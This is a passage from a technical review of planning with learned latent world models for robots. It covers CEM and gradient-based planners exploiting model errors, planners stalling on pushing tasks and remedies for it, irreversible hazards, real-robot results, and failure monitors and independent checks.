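The two findings agree when compared on the same task. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of 0% for the same world model and planner. On Wall, the same planner lost more than half of the problems it had solved. Agrawal and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about PointMaze, not about CEM in general.

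CEM may still be more robust than gradient descent. Liu and colleagues followed H-JEPA's gradient search on AntMaze from 720 restored states. The achieved error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps but was 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. If $\epsilon$ now stands for how much the model underestimates the cost, so that $\hat c = c - \epsilon$, the direction of descent is

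$$-\nabla_a \hat c = -\nabla_a c + \nabla_a \epsilon .$$

The first term improves the real outcome, and the second makes the model's prediction more optimistic. Gradient descent can follow the second term into a narrow region of action space that random samples would rarely hit. CEM moves its distribution only when many of the elites lie in the same direction, which probably protects it from errors confined to such regions. CEM has little protection from an error that covers a broad region, such as the underestimated movement on Wall.

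CEM sometimes fails because its search misses a good plan, rather than because it selects the model's errors. On PushT with DINO-WM, Jia and colleagues scored a known solution for each of 20 problems that CEM had failed. In 17 of them, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates, so these were search failures. On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were also search failures. This is compatible with the adversarial plans on Wall, because a failing plan can have a lower predicted cost than the good plan CEM found earlier but a higher one than a solution CEM never tried.

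## Executing the plan and confirming the result

Even a careful search sometimes picks a bad plan, and replanning limits the resulting error. Suppose a gripper is 20 cm from its goal and the model is off by 30 degrees in the direction it predicts for every movement. If the robot executes a planned 20 cm movement without stopping, it ends 10.4 cm from the goal. If it instead takes a new frame and replans after 10 cm, it is 12.4 cm from the goal when it replans and 6.2 cm away after the next 10 cm. Replanning helps, even though the model's error is unchanged, because the second plan starts from the gripper's real position.

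Replanning works only if the situation changes between plans. Suppose the model predicts that a movement will push a block towards its goal, but the gripper passes beside the block and returns. The next frame looks like the last one, so the planner may choose the same movement again. With replanning, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems described above but only 70% of the Cube problems, where an arm can move without moving the cube.

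### Stalls on pushing tasks

In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) measured how often planners get stuck like this. They used the models and test problems from AdaJEPA, which updates the model during an episode. The 15 pushing settings were seven block shapes, three of them new to the model, and eight visual conditions, such as clean images, blur and a recoloured block. The planner used gradient descent to plan five chunks of five actions each. It executed the first chunk, took a new frame and planned again, up to 30 times. Each new search started from the unexecuted part of the previous plan (a warm start).

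A failed episode counted as a stall if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees between the 20th and 30th steps. In 12 of the 15 settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls. These settings included familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar conditions alone do not explain the stalls. In 10 of those 12 settings, the agent itself hardly moved in 69–96% of the failures.

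In the four settings that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, the model predicted that each executed chunk would lower the cost by 0.030 to 0.095, but the actual reduction was zero. For the T-shaped block, the predicted reduction from one chunk (0.030) was larger than the median cost remaining at the end of a successful episode (0.021).

### Why the planner repeats itself

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues examined 101 stalls at the 25th step, after the agent had been idle for five steps. For each stall, they scored the planner's own plan, 51 simple plans that move the agent straight for one chunk and then hold it still, and eight plans that gradient descent found from random starting points. They computed each plan's cost twice, once from the model's predictions and once from simulated frames.

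The search was not the main problem. Starting the search from random plans found a lower predicted cost in only 5–11% of stalls. In these stalls, the search also never missed a simple plan that was better than staying in place according to both the model and the simulator.

The model's ranking of plans was the larger problem. With the T-shaped block, the predicted cost of staying in place was too low in 98% of stalls, and the predicted cost of the best simple plan was typically 92% too high. The 92% figure may be inflated, because agents in the training recordings rarely move and then hold still. In stalls where a simple plan would have solved the task, the model never ranked such a plan above staying in place. The same cost computed on simulated frames ranked one higher in 58% of these cases with the T-shaped block and 77% on PushT with clean images.

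Better prediction would not resolve every stall. In 45% of the stalls with the T-shaped block, no simple plan lowered even the simulated cost by at least 5% compared with staying. In those cases, the distance to the goal also contributes to the stall.

The wrong ranking leads to endless repetition because the executed chunk usually moves the agent out and back again. Let $G$ be the search, $o_t$ the current frame and $a^{(t)}$ the current plan. The next plan is

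$$a^{(t+1)} = G\big(o_{t+1},\, \text{rest of } a^{(t)}\big).$$

Gradient descent is deterministic once its starting point is set. If the frame and the starting plan are nearly the same as before, so is the result. Lee and colleagues call this a fixed point. In failed episodes, consecutive chunks typically differed by only 7–8%. The success rate stopped rising after about 10 of the 30 steps.

Warm starts had earlier solved the opposite problem, in which the plan kept changing. Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via Retrying* that separate CEM searches could choose a push at one step, a grasp at the next and then a push again, so the robot made no progress. They centred each search on the rest of the previous plan and reduced the variance for all but the last planned step. CEM still samples around that centre, so it can move away from the previous plan.

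In Lee and colleagues' tests, CEM kept changing its plans. Consecutive chunks differed by more than 100%, and no agent was idle. Yet the block stayed in place in 90–99% of the failures in the three settings they report. Random sampling changes which movements the planner tries, but it doesn't correct the model's errors in predicting which ones will help.

### Three ways to break a stall

Lee and colleagues tested one remedy for the repetition and two for the wrong predictions. None of the three changes the model's weights during the episode.

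The residual memory stores the latent $z_i$ before each executed chunk $a_i$, along with the prediction error $r_i = z_{i+1} - P(z_i, a_i)$. When the planner later considers a chunk $a$ from a latent $\hat z$, the program corrects the prediction with the errors from similar situations:

$$\hat z' = P(\hat z, a) + \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\max(1, \sum_i w_i)}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2} - \frac{d(\hat z, z_i)^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right).$$

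Here $d$ is a distance between latents, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_z$ set how quickly the weight falls. Suppose the model predicted 10 units of progress from a chunk that achieved nothing. If the planner considers the same chunk from the same state, the weight is 1 and the corrected prediction is zero progress. A chunk that differs by $\sigma_a$ gets a weight of 0.61, so the correction removes 6.1 units. A very different chunk keeps its full predicted progress, so it now looks better by comparison. The denominator keeps the correction from growing when the memory contains the same error several times.

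Random restarts begin every search from a new random plan instead of the previous one. They need no additional computation, but they do not correct the model.

Fine-tuning happens before deployment. The planner runs on separate problems, and the model then trains on what actually happened, including during stalls. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model for pushing different shapes on 379 such runs and the PushT model on 89, without expert actions or success labels.

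The table gives percentage success rates for gradient-based planning, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes. The model had not trained on the I-shaped, square or red blocks.

| Method | T-shaped | I-shaped | Square | PushT, clean | PushT, red block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 53.3 | 26.0 | 23.3 | 64.0 | 11.3 |
| Memory | 68.7 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 76.7 | 10.7 |
| Random restarts | 66.0 | 44.7 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 14.7 |
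| Fine-tuning | 68.0 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 66.0 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning and memory | 78.7 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 80.7 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning and restarts | 76.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| AdaJEPA | 84.7 | 48.0 | 36.7 | 84.0 | 8.7 |

Averaged over the first four settings, fine-tuning with memory achieved 80% of AdaJEPA's gain, and fine-tuning with restarts achieved 82%. Across seven visual conditions, fine-tuning with memory achieved 72% and fine-tuning with restarts achieved 31%. The memory probably does better in these conditions because it learns from the altered frames, while fine-tuning used only clean ones.

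The remedies also cause some new failures. On 600 fresh episodes, fine-tuning with memory solved 134 that the original planner had failed, but failed 41 that the planner had solved. Fine-tuning with restarts solved 161 of the planner's failures and failed 54 of its successes. Although no agent sat idle after fine-tuning with restarts, the block still stayed in place in 76–92% of the remaining failures, much as with CEM.

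Lee and colleagues conclude that the repeating loop is a large part of what limits these planners, and that fixing it doesn't require changing the weights during an episode. Their evidence is good for gradient-based planning with the AdaJEPA models. But with CEM, the memory added little to fine-tuning, and with DINO-WM and gradient descent, success stayed at 52% with fine-tuning and memory.

In a further test, applying a new random linear change to the predicted latents before every plan helped as much as random restarts. Part of AdaJEPA's gain could therefore come from changing the model between plans, even if the change doesn't improve it. But Zou and colleagues found that random shifts of the predictions did not reproduce AdaJEPA's gain, so this remains uncertain.

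### Failures that these remedies do not fix

On PushT with a red block, none of the methods made a clear difference. The agent kept moving, and the model did not predict progress. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to the encoder. A linear probe could still read the block's position, but its $R^2$ for the block's angle fell from 0.95 on clean images to 0.49 with the red block and 0.37 under strong darkening. The cost then depends little on the angle, so turning the block barely lowers it. Correcting the predictor cannot help much, so a better option is to look for an encoder that handles the new colour.

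PointMaze shows a different exception. In a medium-sized maze, under normal conditions and with strong damping, the agent sat idle in 41–55% of failures, although the model predicted the cost of staying almost perfectly. Simple plans would have moved the agent closer to the goal, but in at least 93% of the idle failures, none of them lowered the cost, even when it was computed on simulated frames. The agent was at a local minimum of the cost, at least among the small movements tested.

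The memory changed success by at most 5.3 points in this maze because there was little prediction error to correct. Random restarts reduced success from 79.3% to 70.7% under normal conditions and from 68.7% to 55.3% with strong damping. In unfamiliar mazes, weighting all predicted frames equally in the cost function raised success from 57.3% to 72.0%, while the memory and restarts each reached 62.0%. A different cost function is therefore worth testing when an agent stalls despite accurate predictions.

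### When a mistake cannot be undone

Replanning also works only if the goal is still reachable after a failed attempt, which it isn't for an agent that has fallen through ice. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, tested LeWorldModel on tasks with such hazards. When an action sometimes leads to a safe crossing and sometimes to a fall, training on squared error makes the model predict an average of the two, which matches neither outcome. The latent distance adds to the problem by giving an agent that has fallen near the goal a better score than one that is safely taking a detour.

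Their method, CoLaP, scores a plan by the expected time to reach the goal. Suppose the path over the ice takes 10 steps, a detour takes 20, and an agent that falls loses the whole episode of 50 steps. With a probability $p$ of falling, the expected time over the ice is

$$10(1-p) + 50p = 10 + 40p .$$

The detour is better if $p$ is above one quarter. With $p = 0.5$, the ice costs 30 steps on average.

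CoLaP estimates this average by sampling eight possible futures for each plan. A small network adds random variation to LeWorldModel's predictions and is trained to make the samples spread out like the real outcomes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained this network on 5,000 episodes that were not in LeWorldModel's training data, since the model's errors on its own training episodes would be too small. They also used the simulator's position records to give the network more examples of the moments before a hazard. Those moments would be harder to identify on a real robot.

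CoLaP needs a distance that depends on direction. Falling takes one step, so the distance from the edge of the ice to a fallen agent is at most 1. If distances were the same in both directions, the distance back to the edge would also be at most 1. An agent that was 8 steps from the goal when it fell would then count as at most 9 steps away, so the fall would barely increase the estimated time. CoLaP's distance can differ by direction, and its training keeps consecutive frames within one step of each other while pushing other pairs apart. Since no recording leads out of the water, the distance from a fallen agent to the goal becomes large without any failure labels.

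On four navigation and reaching tasks, success averaged 55.4% with one predicted future and the latent distance. Sampling futures raised it to 61.9%, the new distance alone to 67.9%, and the two together to 88.9%. With the same sampled futures but a symmetric time estimate, success was 61.1%. With one predicted future, a search about 20 times larger improved success on only one of the four tasks, by 10 points.

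CoLaP's plans can also branch depending on what the agent sees, such as a switch that shows which of two doors is locked. Branching raised the average only from 88.9% to 91.4%, because the agent sees no sign of a fall before it happens.

The method did not help on tasks that require moving objects. On a task where a cube could slip into a hole, it solved 0.5% of problems. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to latents that barely change with the cube's position, so the planner drops the cube and matches the arm's pose to the goal image. On PushT with a pit, CoLaP solved 13.5% of problems, compared with 37.5% for LeWorldModel's own planner. The safe route around the pit first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal image, and five chunks are rarely enough to complete the route.

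### Training the encoder to separate one-way changes

Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, makes the encoder learn direction. The distance from a latent $x$ to a latent $y$ counts only the components that increase:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i).$$

If an upright cup is embedded at $(5, 0)$ and a tipped cup at $(0, 1)$, the distance from upright to tipped is 1 and the distance from tipped to upright is 5. Training brings each frame closer to a later frame of the same recording than to frames from other recordings. In the recordings, a tipped cup never leads to an upright one, so the distance from tipped to upright grows.

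During planning, the score adds the distance from the predicted latent to the goal and the distance back. Components that increase count on the way there, and components that decrease count on the way back, so this round trip has the length

$$\sum_i |\hat z_i - z_{g,i}| .$$

This sum is symmetric, but it can still penalize a fall because it includes the distance back. The symmetric distance in the CoLaP argument, by contrast, had to assign a short distance to the step into the fall. The directed training also matters. When Hu trained the encoder with a symmetric distance instead, 33% of trials with distant goals in the cup task ended with a tipped cup, compared with none for the directed version.

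The table shows how often planning failed for the most distant goals, which were 40 steps away in most tasks and 15 in Pendulum. The other three methods used the same network and data but prevented collapse in different ways, one of which was LeWorldModel's.

| Task | Change that cannot be undone | Other three methods | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | A hard push tips the cup | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | The agent walks off an edge | 41–76% | 1% |
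| Sokoban | A box gets stuck against a wall or in a corner | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pendulum | The pole falls | 49–65% | 33% |

Prediction errors do not explain the difference. With exact predictions from the true physics, LeWorldModel's training method still failed in 42% of Cliff trials and 54% of Cup trials.

These worlds are very small, with images 32 pixels wide and five possible actions. Sense and CoLaP also learn that a change is irreversible when the recordings never show it being undone. If an operator always moves a cube from left to right, moving it back may look impossible even though it is easy. Hu avoided this by recording random actions, but a real robot that learned this way would have to tip over objects such as cups many times.

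### Tests on real robots

An evaluator can read the task distance directly from a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to measure or judge the outcome. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes tests of V-JEPA 2-AC on two robot arms in different laboratories, neither of which supplied training data. Each robot had one uncalibrated camera. In three reaching tests, the gripper came within 4 cm of its goal position. This measurement does not depend on the encoder because it uses the gripper's position instead of the image.

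The table gives average success over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Images supplied | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | One goal image | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | One goal image | 75% | 75% |
| Pick up and place | Two subgoal images and one goal image | 80% | 65% |

For picking up and placing, the planner pursued an image of the grasp for four steps, then one of the object near its destination for ten, then one of the object in place for four. This fixed schedule needs no test of whether the robot is holding the object, but the planner moves on to the second image after four steps even if the grasp is unfinished. The number of trials is also small, so the 16 successes in 20 trials with the cup are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

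The camera's position affects the results. The model has to infer from the image which way each action will move the gripper, and this is ambiguous if the robot's base is out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments, so the success rates apply to a well-placed camera. Replanning can compensate for a moderate error in direction, as in the example at the start. But if the error is more than about 75 degrees, a 10 cm step does not bring the gripper closer to a goal 20 cm away.

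Newer experiments use only one goal image. With one fixed camera and another on the wrist, the largest *RoboJEPA* model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. These rates are not directly comparable with those of V-JEPA 2-AC, which had subgoal images for pick-and-place.

*RoboJEPA* also includes a simulated test in which the arm has the same pose at the start and in the goal image, so a planner cannot pass by matching the arm's pose and has to push the object. No model trained with less than about $10^{22}$ computing operations succeeded, even though the test only required the object to move towards its target.

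### Keeping track of the object while retrying

A robot can retry only if its planner detects that the object is not where the last plan should have put it. Early visual MPC captured a new frame at every step but used its previous prediction for the object's position. If the object slipped, the next plan started from the wrong position, and the errors accumulated.

Registration corrected this by finding the object again in each new frame. Ebert and colleagues show a robot that pushes an object, loses it, then grasps it and pulls it to the goal. In simulation, registration did only modestly worse than using the object's true position.

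They measured success by the object's final distance from its goal, which is a better test than comparing whole images. But the threshold was generous, since the reported success rates allowed the object to be up to 15 pixels away in an image only 64 pixels wide. Letting the registration network confirm success by itself would also be risky. The planner's cost already uses the network's estimate, so if the network follows the wrong object, the cost and the check will both be wrong.

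### A warning before the robot moves

It would be better still to detect a bad plan before executing it. Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, tested a monitor for LeWorldModel that needs no examples of failure. It examines how the predictor responds to its inputs. For a part $g$ of the network with input $x$, the centroid is

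$$c = J_g(x)^\top \mathbf 1 ,$$

where $J_g(x)$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. Each component of $c$ shows how much the sum of the outputs changes when one input changes slightly. The monitor flags a plan if the cosine similarity between two predictor centroids falls below a threshold, 0.997 on PushT and 0.993 on TwoRoom.

Walker and colleagues tested it on goals 75 steps away, with 250 episodes per task. On PushT, it flagged 72 episodes, and all of them failed. On TwoRoom, it flagged 125, of which 3.8% succeeded. For goals 25 steps away, its false-alarm rate was 0% on PushT and 1% on TwoRoom.

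Only the presence of a flag is therefore informative. The reported success rates imply that 203 PushT episodes failed, of which the monitor missed 131. On TwoRoom, it caught about 120 of 163 failures.

The planner then replaced the goal in flagged episodes with one 50 steps away. It reached this closer goal in 26.4% of the flagged episodes on PushT and 29.6% on TwoRoom. Walker and colleagues count these as successes, which raises the overall rate from 18.8% to 26.4% on PushT and from 34.8% to 48.0% on TwoRoom. Choosing the same number of episodes at random gave 22.8% and 38.4%, so the monitor selected useful cases. But a user who asked for the original goal would not count reaching the closer one as a success.

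Walker and colleagues present the monitor as running at the first planning call, but they define its score with a centroid from the end of the episode. Anyone rebuilding the monitor would have to find their own replacement for that centroid.

On these distant goals, the planner's own predicted cost identified failures almost as well as the best centroid scores. Its AUROC was 0.947 on PushT and 0.945 on TwoRoom, compared with 0.960 and 0.978 for the centroid scores. Predicted cost could not identify adversarial plans on Wall and Cube. It probably works better here because many plans for a goal 75 steps away do not appear to reach it, so their cost stays high, while adversarial plans have a low cost.

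### Which checks are independent

A check that uses the same encoder as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. For example, because of perceptual aliasing, the encoder may represent a cube beside its target almost the same way as a cube at the target. An independent check needs a measurement that the goal score does not use. For a cube on a table, this could come from a ruler, a second camera with its own object detector, or a person looking at the table after the arm has moved away.

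| Check | What it shares with the goal score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Encoder, predictor and distance | Errors in any of the three |
| Achieved cost of the final frame | Encoder and distance | Different states with similar latents |
| Centroid monitor | Encoder and predictor | Many failures, including 131 of 203 on PushT |
| Learned time to the goal | Encoder | Information that the encoder has dropped |
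| Registration to the goal image | Camera, and in visual MPC the cost itself | Hidden objects and objects of the same colour |
| Gripper position from joint sensors | Nothing, if the score uses only images | Whether the object has moved |
| Separate camera or scale | Nothing, if the planner does not use it | Whatever that sensor cannot measure |
| Object position measured by hand or read from a simulator | Nothing | Requirements that the success rule leaves out |
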